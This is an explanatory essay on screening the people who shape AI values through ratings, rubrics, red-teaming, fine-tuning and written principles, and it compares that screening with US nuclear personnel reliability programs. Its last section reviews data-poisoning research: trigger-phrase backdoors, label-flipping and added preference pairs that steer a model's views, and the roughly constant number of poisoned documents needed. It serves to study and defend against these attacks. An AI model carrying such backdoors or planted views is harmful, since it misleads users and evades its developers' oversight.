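# Vetting and monitoring the people whose judgments shape AI values

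## How people's judgments enter a model, and the argument for screening them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. This makes the model knowledgeable and fluent but leaves open much of how it will behave. Its developers then train it further on examples, comparisons and instructions that show how they want it to act, such as when to refuse a request, how blunt to be, and how to handle a political question. People supply or design that material, so their judgments about good and bad answers become tendencies in the model. Those tendencies are roughly what people mean by an AI's values.

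Anyone who wanted to change a model's values could try to do it through the people whose judgments shape them, and one proposed protection is to screen those people. Screening means vetting people before they get access and monitoring their conduct, work or circumstances afterwards. The United States does both with people who work with nuclear weapons, through the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) and the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (HRP). Whether AI companies should do something comparable depends a good deal on whom they would screen, because the people who shape a model range from a student rating answers at home for 15 dollars an hour to an engineer who can alter the model itself.

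### Who does the shaping

Raters, also called annotators, are paid to compare, score or correct a model's answers. Most crowd raters never deal with the company whose model they are training. They work through a vendor such as Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One worker in India described the job as checking and comparing two models' answers to the same prompt. Outlier hides its clients behind code names such as Jellyfish Rubrics, and most of the workers do not know who the client is. Software monitors how long they work, but its purpose is to calculate pay. Crowd raters can influence only the ratings and any corrections or prompts the task calls for.

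Expert contractors do similar work in fields where a layperson could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, at advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. An AI system interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff review the result. Those hired use a rubric, a detailed marking scheme, to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discussed why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text. An expert who writes a rubric has wider influence than one who fills it in, because a developer can use the same rubric on thousands of answers.

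Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can measure the failure or train it away. Some work for AI laboratories and others for outside firms. Irregular sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and governments, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that three people from Irregular helped write. Red-teamers often work on models that the public has not seen. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), some developers may be more willing to show sensitive training material to outside evaluators who work on site. Red-teamers influence a model's values mostly indirectly, because a developer can train away the failures they report but will probably release the model with any they withhold.

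Fine-tuning staff are the laboratory employees who choose the data, reward signals and instructions for training after the initial stage, and they can affect nearly every part of it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that most of the data for this later training comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to corrupt it. An insider can also study the filters meant to catch bad data and write data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior researchers, who handle training pipelines and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without attracting much notice, and about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

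The people who write a model's principles also work for the laboratory. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A writer may hold other powers too. For example, Amanda Askell, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, also works on the training that puts it into effect.

These five roles leave out some people whom no personnel program could reach. One widely used preference dataset consists of votes on Reddit, cast by people who had no idea they were training anything, and developers also learn from the thumbs-up that ordinary users give to answers.

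### One rating, from the screen to the model

Suppose a prompt asks how to tell a friend that her business plan is weak. A rater compares two answers, one frank and one that flatters her, and picks the frank one. The vendor stores the prompt, both answers and the choice. Many thousands of these records make up a preference dataset.

The usual way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, set out in three steps. Developers begin by fine-tuning the model on good example answers. Next they train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and developers assume that the scores relate to choices as follows:

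P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*))))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks *a* is 50 percent. If *a* leads by 1, the chance is about 73 percent, and if it leads by 2, about 88 percent. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of −log P over all the recorded pairs. Each record pushes on the gap between its two scores in proportion to 1 − P, so a choice that the reward model gave a 12 percent chance pushes about seven times as hard (0.88) as one it gave an 88 percent chance (0.12).

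A surprising rating gets more weight than an expected one, at least until other ratings counteract it. If 100 people judged the same pair and 70 chose *a*, the best-fitting lead for *a* would be ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If one of the 70 had switched, it would be 0.80. Real datasets seldom have 100 opinions on a pair, so the reward model has to pool ratings across different prompts. The formula has no term for who the rater was or why they chose as they did.

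An odd rating doesn't stand out much either. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained a reward model on about 44,000 clean comparisons of how helpful answers were, and it agreed with the human choice on 72 percent of pairs it had not seen. The model was small by current standards, and some of the mismatches were surely model errors. But people also disagree about answers, and a dishonest choice can look like ordinary disagreement.

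In the last step, developers train the main model to produce answers that score highly. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simple method called Best-of-N. For each prompt, the model generated 32 answers, the reward model scored them, and the researchers added the top one to a new set of examples for further fine-tuning. They ran three rounds. Other methods adjust the model more continuously, and some skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs.

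A rater who prefers a frank answer about a business plan slightly raises the score of frank answers generally, including answers to prompts that no rater ever saw. RLHF is useful because a limited number of judgments spreads in this way, but an attacker can exploit the same effect. Baumgärtner and colleagues steered what a model said about chosen companies and groups by using corrupted preference pairs that made up 1 to 5 percent of the data.

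### From many raters to fewer authors

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, but a model can make them too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model receives a list of written principles, criticises and revises its own answers according to them, and judges which of several answers fits them best. Those judgments can replace the rater's choice in the formula above without changing the mathematics. The preference then comes from a model's interpretation of the principles.

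Anthropic has trained its Claude models with versions of this method since 2023. Claude uses its constitution to generate many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, according to the company's announcement *Claude's new constitution*. The current text, from January 2026, is about 20,000 words long. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed its use in training on examples and in reinforcement learning. The title page of *Claude's Constitution* names Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by three other people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Askell wrote most of it, according to the Wikipedia article *Amanda Askell*.

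OpenAI spreads the writing of its Model Spec more widely. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people had contributed text, any employee could propose changes, and people from many departments approved the final version. In late October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Developers and users can still direct a model's work within boundaries that the company sets.

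Even dozens of authors are far fewer than the tens of thousands of contractors on a platform like Outlier. A rater who made 200 of the 44,000 comparisons in the dataset above would account for less than half a percent of them, but a single sentence in a constitution can affect every comparison a model makes under it. Rubrics have a similar but weaker effect, since one expert sets the standard and other people, or a model, apply it.

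I̶t would be easy to conclude that the authors are now the people to worry about.

Yet their work is the easiest to inspect. Colleagues review it, the companies publish it, and a bad principle written in plain English is easier to spot than a bad rating among thousands. The text also does not fully determine how the finished model behaves. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as an interface rather than an implementation, and concedes that its released models do not fully follow it. Fine-tuning staff usually turn the principles into training data. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, have experimented with training a model on AI-written fiction and on documents about who Claude is. Readers cannot tell from the constitution which stories the researchers chose.

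### What screening would look for

"Trustworthy" runs together at least four things that a check on a person might try to establish.

Checking identity means confirming that the person at the keyboard is the one the company thinks it hired. Gekker and colleagues note that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and vendors recruit many raters entirely online. A competence check, such as Mercor's interview, tests whether the person can do the work. This matters because an honest expert who is wrong about tax law will teach a model the same errors.

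Reliability means steady conduct, particularly under stress. A reliable person follows the instructions late in a long shift, admits mistakes and keeps passwords private. The two nuclear programs are named for this quality. Loyalty means working for the stated purpose of the job rather than secretly for someone or something else. The US government's guidelines for security clearances address loyalty through factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that laboratories adapt those guidelines for their most sensitive posts and judge people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality.

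A person can pass on one of these and fail on another. For example, an impostor may be a punctual and excellent rater, and a devoted employee may be careless. The tools for checking them also differ. Ordinary commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues, which helps with identity and perhaps a little with reliability. A government clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and sometimes includes a polygraph.

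Loyalty is different from holding approved opinions, and the difference matters more for raters than for people who guard warheads, because a rater's views are part of what the company is paying for, while a guard's views on abortion have no effect on the warhead. If the company turns away people whose preferences it dislikes, it has picked the model's values before anyone has rated anything. A fairer test of loyalty would be whether raters report the judgments they honestly reached under the instructions. A rater with unpopular politics can pass that test, but one who inflates the scores of a sponsor's product fails it, whatever their politics.

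In practice, it is hard to screen people for risk without also screening their opinions. Gekker and colleagues count ideology among the things that can lead insiders, meaning people with authorised access, to misuse that access, and an investigator who reads social media will see irrelevant opinions as well as relevant ones. Banerjee and Aarne warn that tests of models for ideological bias easily become politicised, because they always involve a subjective judgment about what is neutral. Tests of people would probably have the same problem.

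### The argument in six premises

The case for screening the people who shape AI values can be laid out like this:

1. People in these roles can change what a model values, in ways that its developer did not intend.
2. Some of them would do so, or would let others do it.
3. Screening can tell those people from the rest.
4. The number of innocent people whom it wrongly excludes is tolerable.
5. Its effects on the workforce are tolerable too.
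6. No cheaper safeguard does as well.

Therefore AI developers should screen people in these roles, in a manner comparable to nuclear programs.

The conclusion follows for a given role only if all six premises hold for that role. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would be only about 26 percent confident that all six hold. The premises are surely not independent, so the figure is only a caution against accepting the argument just because every step sounds plausible.

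The words "or would let others do it" also cover people with no bad intentions. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* quotes a US definition of insider threat that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes an engineer who falls for a phishing email as well as a spy. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely culprits in deliberate attacks, which is an expert judgment rather than a measured rate. They name foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as motives.

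Few defenders of screening would claim that it sorts people perfectly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats thorough vetting as evidence that a developer is safe, but notes that even the best personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, since foreign agents are difficult to catch. The argument for screening therefore has to be that it catches or deters enough dangerous people to justify its drawbacks. Some innocent people lose work, and Gekker and colleagues, who favour stronger checks, accept that overly strict ones can slow laboratories' research and put off talented recruits.

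The premise about cheaper safeguards has the most disputable wording. Banerjee and Aarne treat insider threat programs as one layer among several, alongside audits of training data, tests of the finished model and controls on what it can do once in use. On their view, a developer might want screening even if another safeguard worked better, because the two would miss different things. A defender of screening could therefore weaken the premise to say that screening adds enough protection beyond what the other safeguards provide. That may be true for a laboratory's engineers, but it is much less obvious for crowd raters, whose work a company can check by asking someone else the same question.

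The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Comparable to nuclear programs" could mean using the same procedures, with something like the PRP's system of certifying each person and continuing to monitor them. Or it could mean only being as serious, by working out how much harm a person in each post could do and taking proportionate care over who fills it. Current proposals for AI laboratories mostly lean towards the second meaning. A 2025 report from RAND, a research organisation, looked for lessons for AI developers in how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, made personnel security one of five parts of a national effort to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Gekker and colleagues describe two routes. One extends government clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts, and the other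 borrows selected parts of the clearance process without issuing a clearance.

Gekker and colleagues illustrate the need for checks with examples of infiltration and theft, such as a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Someone stealing a model needs access to its weights or the company's files, but a rater may be able to corrupt its values using only the tasks they are already assigned. A program that decides how closely to vet people based on the secrets they can access could therefore miss some of the people whose judgments a model learns from.

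## What nuclear personnel reliability programs require

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) sorts nuclear posts mainly by what their holders could do to a weapon, and only then decides what clearance they need. Its rules depend on two terms. "Access" is the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, a critical part of a weapon system, or the materials that control a launch. "Technical knowledge" is enough understanding to do so on purpose without normal monitoring catching it.

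People who have both access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them hold "critical" posts, as does anyone who could cause a launch or who controls the codes. People who have access without that knowledge, such as crane operators, hold "controlled" posts, as do most of the armed guards. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification.

### One candidate, from clearance to removal

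Before a technician starts maintaining nuclear missiles, a critical post, she must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, normally based on an investigation completed in the past five years. A controlled post requires only Secret eligibility. If her investigation is still under way, her unit can sometimes certify her provisionally based on an older one. Her entry pass then shows her provisional status, and she may not form a two-person team with another provisionally certified colleague. She undergoes a new investigation every five years. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations.

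Next, specially trained medical staff review her health records, including her mental health and dental records. They arrange a mental health consultation if something suggests she needs one, but the manual doesn't require routine psychological testing.

A certifying official decides whether to certify a candidate, and must have enough personal contact with her to keep judging her reliability afterwards. The official reads her personnel file, checks that she could become a competent technician, and interviews her in person. The interview covers why the post matters and what she will have to report about herself and her colleagues. She also takes drug tests.

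Some facts disqualify a person automatically, such as drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, or having ever used a drug that can cause flashbacks. Otherwise the official weighs her conduct, mental health, finances, drinking and any criminal record, along with any mitigating circumstances, and reaches an "overall common sense judgment". For example, debts from a medical emergency count against her less than gambling debts. She must also show allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. Losing the official's confidence also disqualifies her, and a commander could misuse a ground that broad against a subordinate he disliked.

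Once a person is certified, an official must keep observing her on and off duty. She has agreed to let officials see her medical, police, employment and credit records. If she starts a medicine that might impair her, the official may take her off nuclear duties until she finishes it. A suspension lasts up to three months at first and can be extended to a year at most. It does not start the process of decertifying her.

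Decertification is more serious. The official must give her written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official then reviews the case. If the senior official agrees, the decertification goes on her permanent record. She can return if the cause has gone away. After an alcohol use disorder, she must complete treatment and a year of strict aftercare, and receive a favourable psychological evaluation. The manual requires the services to ensure due process but does not itself provide for an independent hearing.

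### The Energy Department and the civilian reactors

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with the most sensitive category of bomb material. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Human Reliability Program*, 2004) limit each certification to 12 months. Each renewal requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a check of the person's security file. Everyone takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and has two hours to report for them. A psychologist interviews each person every year and gives a written or similar standard test on entry and every third year after that.

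Before the medical assessment, the employer must give the doctor an analysis of what the job involves. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) had recommended several of these features for the PRP, including standard psychological tests and telling the doctor what work the candidate would do.

The two departments also have different rules on hallucinogens. A single use of a drug that could cause flashbacks permanently disqualifies someone from the PRP, while the HRP will take the same person after five years without use or flashbacks. The same evidence is unlikely to support both rules.

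The HRP gives people more ways to contest a removal. Temporary removal alone is not a reason to cut someone's pay. Someone who loses certification has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or for a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Either side can then appeal to an under secretary. But the person must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary, and the judge must resolve any doubt against them, so the program deliberately accepts some false alarms.

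Private companies run most American civilian reactors under federal rules. Anyone who wants to enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort must pass checks on identity, employment, credit and criminal history, plus a psychological assessment. Supervisors and co-workers then watch for worrying behaviour. If the plant denies someone access, they can ask for an impartial internal review, which offers much less protection than a hearing before a judge.

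Separate rules cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue. Plants now randomly test 50% of their workforce each year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting the rate to 25% for most of the plants' own employees, but not for reactor operators, security personnel or supervisors of critical work. The proposal is based on about 35 years of data. Contractors have tested positive two to three times as often as employees.

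According to the same proposal, about 25 to 30 percent of each year's drug-test violations are attempts to cheat the test, mostly by people who hand in urine that is not their own. That figure includes only the attempts that the plants caught. The commission wants to let plants test saliva more widely, because a collector can watch the person give the sample.

### Who loses certification, and why

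In 1975 the PRP covered 119,625 people, according to figures that Abrams obtained from the Defense Department. By 1990, with fewer weapons and storage sites to look after, it covered 66,510. The department decertified between 4 and 5 percent of them a year until 1983, and around 3 percent a year from 1985. Over the 16 years it decertified 66,133 people, on these grounds:

| Ground for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
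|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, convictions or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

These numbers are old, and newer ones would not be directly comparable. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a GAO audit for Congress, describes how the Air Force, after reviews in 2014, began to certify its nuclear security forces under its standards for carrying firearms instead of the PRP. The services still have to send the Pentagon a yearly count.

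None of the grounds is espionage or sabotage. The current form for the yearly count has nine categories, including finances and sexual harassment, but none for hostile intent. A caught spy would presumably appear under criminal conduct or security violations. So the figures cannot show that hostile insiders are rare, although they probably are.

They do show that the program is good at finding problems that leave physical evidence or a record. A laboratory can detect cocaine in urine, a doctor can read a diagnosis in a file, and a drunk-driving arrest leaves a police record. No comparable test or record exists for a plan to betray one's employer, and someone with such a plan will try to look like a model colleague. In the terms used earlier, these programs mostly check reliability and leave much of the checking for loyalty to the clearance investigation, with a polygraph for some posts.

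The removal rate also depends on policy. Abrams thinks it fell in the 1980s mainly because the military's drug testing and "zero tolerance" rule reduced drug use. He also infers from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear force at any one time. This is less convincing, because the program had removed those people, some of them for a poor attitude.

### How the programs have failed

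The Bangor submarine base in Washington State had about 1,000 people certified under the Personnel Reliability Program in 1989. That January a young certified Marine killed himself in a guard tower at the base's weapons facility. He had been talking about suicide for weeks and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it. In July a certified missile technician from one of the submarines murdered an elderly couple. The following January, according to the official account, another technician shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk and then killed himself. The Navy later learned that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and had claimed to be a trained assassin, none of which his superiors had heard about.

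Abrams, who tells these stories, takes them as a sign of how hard it is to ensure stability even with a well-developed screening system. They show that the PRP's main source of information, a person's daily coworkers, can fail completely, though none of these people misused a nuclear weapon, which is what the program exists to prevent.

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) failed again at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers there had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug possession. Dozens of officers had cheated or had known about it and kept quiet, although the PRP demands the highest standards of integrity for their posts.

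Better screening would probably not have helped much, because when that many certified people break the same rule together, the job is a more likely cause than their characters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents Happen—They Shouldn’t Lead to Nuclear Disaster* reports that some people blamed the cheating and the drug use on heavy pressure and low morale. The Air Force's remedy also suggests that the job was the problem. It made the tests pass/fail, so that officers no longer needed a perfect score every time to advance, according to a fact sheet carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

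According to GAO, the 2014 reviews found that the reliability programs were too complex, and that inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units focused on passing them rather than on whether their people were reliable.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, collects insider cases from nuclear and other guarded organisations. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, which is a strong argument for screening. But they also warn organisations not to assume that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will act on warning signs, or that insiders always work alone (two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together in 1984).

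### Why removals do not measure prevented harm

The PRP's 66,133 removals don't show whether it prevented any nuclear disasters, because the count would be the same either way. If one in 10,000 of the people removed would otherwise have caused a disaster, the program prevented six or seven, but if the true figure was one in 10 million, it almost certainly prevented none.

The safety record doesn't settle whether the PRP works either. Rowan (2015) points out in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever been detonated accidentally or launched without authorisation. But the PRP has never worked alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) lists it as one administrative procedure in a system that also has engineered safety features, guards and fences. Any of these, or luck, might explain the record.

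Britain offers a rough comparison. Abrams found that around 1990 it did no special screening of its nuclear weapons personnel beyond the ordinary checks of fitness for military service. It has had no unauthorised launch either. But Britain has far fewer weapons, and unauthorised launches are so rare that decades without one are weak evidence about any country's methods. Screening also helps by deterring people who know they would fail, but nobody can count how many never apply.

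### What the programs rely on

Whatever good the nuclear programs do, they do it under conditions that AI developers only partly share.

One requirement is that somebody knows each worker. Everyone in the PRP had a certifying official who saw them regularly, even in 1990, when the program covered more than twice as many people as the 30,000 contractors that Mercor hired in 2025. Large numbers are therefore less of an obstacle than they might seem. But crowd raters have no such official, and expert contractors on short projects probably don't either. An outside red-teamer has a manager, though at another company, and only fine-tuning staff reliably work among people who would notice a change in them.

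These programs also draw on the state's powers. The Defense Department can see service members' medical information without their permission, though it needs permission from civilians and contractors. Private companies that operate reactors run demanding programs too, under a federal rule that binds all of them. An AI laboratory acting alone could probably persuade well-paid engineers to accept some of these requirements. It would have a harder time getting medical files from raters paid 15 dollars an hour, or checking police records in all the countries where they live.

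Nuclear weapons are also kept in particular places, so a supervisor who loses trust in someone can remove most of the danger by barring them from the building the same day. An AI laboratory can close an engineer's account just as fast, and some red-teamers work on site. But a crowd rater works at home, and any corrupt ratings stay in the dataset after the rater has gone. If the developer has already trained a model on those ratings, deleting them will not repair the model.

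The two-person rule should be the easiest part to copy. In its basic form, nobody is alone with a weapon, and each of the two people can recognise a wrong act by the other. When Abrams wrote, launching land-based missiles required a decision by four officers in two separate capsules, and officers in any other capsule could send a command to stop the launch. Dumas (2001) objects that handing responsibility to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. The assassination of Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards supports his objection.

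AI developers can partly answer that objection. Two raters can judge the same pair of answers without knowing about each other, which makes collusion much harder than it is for two guards on the same shift. For fine-tuning staff, a laboratory can require a second engineer to approve any change to the training data or reward signals. This is closer to the nuclear rule and, like it, is vulnerable to collusion.

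Nuclear authorities often accept this sort of supervision in place of vetting. Under the PRP, a person does not count as having access while certified staff who could detect a wrong act are watching. Before the Energy Department adds a post to the HRP, managers must check whether tighter controls would make that unnecessary, and use them if practicable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed letting companies that build reactors escort certain construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug and alcohol program. Applying the same approach to crowd raters would mean checking their ratings first and vetting the raters only if those checks fell short.

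Supervision works only if the supervisor can tell that something is wrong, and the greatest advantage of nuclear work over AI development is that problems are easier to recognize. Plutonium missing from a vault shows up in the inventory, and a technician has no innocent reason to take it home. In AI development, a rater who prefers the worse of two answers may just have a different opinion, and an engineer who describes a change to the reward signal as an experiment may well be telling the truth.

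The PRP puts people who could tamper undetected in its stricter category, critical positions. By that standard, fine-tuning staff are the closest equivalent in AI to people in those positions. A crowd rater whose work someone else repeats is more like an escorted visitor. Red-teamers are harder to place because one who hides a serious failure looks the same as one who never found it. The only way to tell them apart is to have someone else test the same parts of the model.

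## How far one person can change a model

The case for screening starts from the premise that a person in one of these roles can change a model's values in ways its developer did not intend. Researchers have tested this by deliberately corrupting training data, a method called data poisoning, and measuring how the trained model behaves. Nearly all of their experiments imitate people who rate answers or write examples. Laboratory staff can do more to a model, but the evidence about them is more indirect.

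### A user with a vote

The weakest attacker in these experiments is an ordinary user, who can only type prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attacker, who prompted a model into sometimes producing a false statement, then upvoted that statement and downvoted the true alternative. Their main model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker.

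Some of the false statements described "wags", animals that do not exist. The model picked the false description on 5 percent of two-option questions before the attack and on 51 or 65 percent afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed the attack.

The change was shallower than it looks from those numbers. When the researchers simply asked what a wag was, the model usually gave the answer it had learned before the attack. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16 percent of the time. The attack worked better on coding habits. After 200 poisoned votes, the model switched off a standard security check in 60 percent of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model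 already tends to do than to make it contradict what it knows. A careless coding habit is also closer to a value than a false belief about an animal is, because it shows up in the model's ordinary work.

The training method mattered too. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model, the false answers made up only 11 percent of responses to two-option questions and 5 percent of responses to open-ended ones. The paper calls these effects comparable to the earlier ones, which overstates the similarity.

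A user who supplies a tenth of all feedback is unusual, so another test, which used a much smaller share, is more worrying. The researchers mixed 100 votes for fake financial news with 10,000 honest votes on other subjects. The model then chose the fake headline 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without those 100 votes. No company can vet its users, so a laboratory that screened its raters but trained on unfiltered user votes would still be exposed.

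### A rater who can only choose

Many paid raters cannot write the answers and only choose the better of two. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few choices such a rater would have to falsify to get a given result.

Suppose the reward model represents each answer as a list of features and scores it by a weighted sum of them. For pair *i*, let φᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features, θᵢ the share of raters who chose the first answer, and Pᵢ the share that the reward model predicts. Training settles on the weights for which

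Σ φᵢ (θᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

The ratings affect the reward model only through the sum Σ φᵢθᵢ, so two sets of false ratings with the same sum produce the same model. An attacker can therefore use the smaller set. The difference in size tends to be larger when the dataset has many more pairs than the model has features.

To test this, Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer by reversing 5 percent of the ratings, and looked for a version that needed fewer reversals. They trained three models of up to 13 billion parameters with DPO. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the new version needed 20 to 30 percent fewer reversals and was somewhat weaker, but it still made the largest model's answers 127 percent longer on average, compared with 163 percent under the original attack. The reduction in reversals was 8 to 13 percent on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and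 there was no reduction on a dataset of 3,820.

So the 5 percent in many of these experiments is not a minimum. But the theory assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and change any rating in it, whereas a crowd rater sees only their own tasks. The analysis better fits someone who handles the finished dataset, such as a manager at a data vendor or an engineer at the laboratory.

### Whether honest data dilutes the poison

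The biggest test of whether a large honest majority drowns out a few bad contributors came in October 2025 from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase is present, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text in which the phrase came before gibberish.

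The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

Raters do not write the web pages that these documents simulated, but Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to raters' work. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. They note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

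A model with one of these backdoors behaves normally until someone types the trigger, and then it produces gibberish. Its outlook doesn't change, so the result doesn't show that 250 examples can change a model's values. Anthropic's own summary describes the gibberish as a low-stakes behaviour and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors added during initial training would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

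A more basic reason for doubt is that thousands of honest ratings bear on frankness, and each one counteracts an attacker who wants the model to flatter. By contrast, ordinary training text does not contain the trigger phrase, so nothing in it teaches the model to respond to the phrase differently. Hillel and colleagues say honest votes failed to dilute their fake news for a similar reason, since most of those votes concerned other things.

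*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses an attacker who wants to dictate the model's behaviour in every situation and can add any preference pairs to the dataset. The researchers calculated a number of added pairs that is always enough for the attack to succeed. This number grows in proportion to the number of honest pairs already in the dataset, and it also depends on how far the desired behaviour is from the starting model's.

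A number that is always enough may be far more than an attacker needs. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also derived a minimum. Leaving out rounding, it has the form

*n* ≥ *c* (*d* − *t*)² − *m*

where *d* is the distance between the starting model and the target, *t* is how near a miss the attacker will accept, *m* is the number of honest pairs, and *c* is a constant. Because the formula subtracts *m*, a large honest dataset pushes the minimum below zero, and then it guarantees nothing. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites this work as proof that misleading a model may take a large poisoned set. That is fair when the target is distant and the honest dataset is small, but it gives no assurance about datasets of the size that companies use.

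### What survives the whole of training

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) started much of this research. Rando and Tramèr added a secret word to some prompts and reversed the preferences so that the harmful answer was marked as better. They then ran full RLHF, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, for the last step. After training, adding the word to a prompt made the model give harmful answers on many subjects. Later researchers put the share of poisoned data that this attack needs at about 4 percent.

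Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, designed RankPoison, the attack that Kusaka and colleagues later made more efficient. They reversed 5 percent of the safety ratings used to train a 7-billion-parameter model, choosing those whose reversal would lengthen its answers without making them noticeably less safe. After full training with PPO, the average answer had grown from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments).

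In Best-of-Venom, Baumgärtner and colleagues added new preference pairs instead of reversing existing ones. For one dataset, each attack added 2,000 pairs promoting a positive or negative view of a single target, such as Shell, Pfizer or refugees. A clean reward model scored the planted answer above the best original one 22 percent of the time, and a poisoned model did so 88 percent of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. A single round of further training often doubled how frequently the language model expressed the planted view.

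Fu and colleagues (2024) compared many models and attacks in *PoisonBench* and found a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the effect. This means the relation looks like a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale. Raising the share in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number of poisoned pairs, so such a relation doesn't show which of them matters. Souly and colleagues separated the two by varying the amount of clean data.

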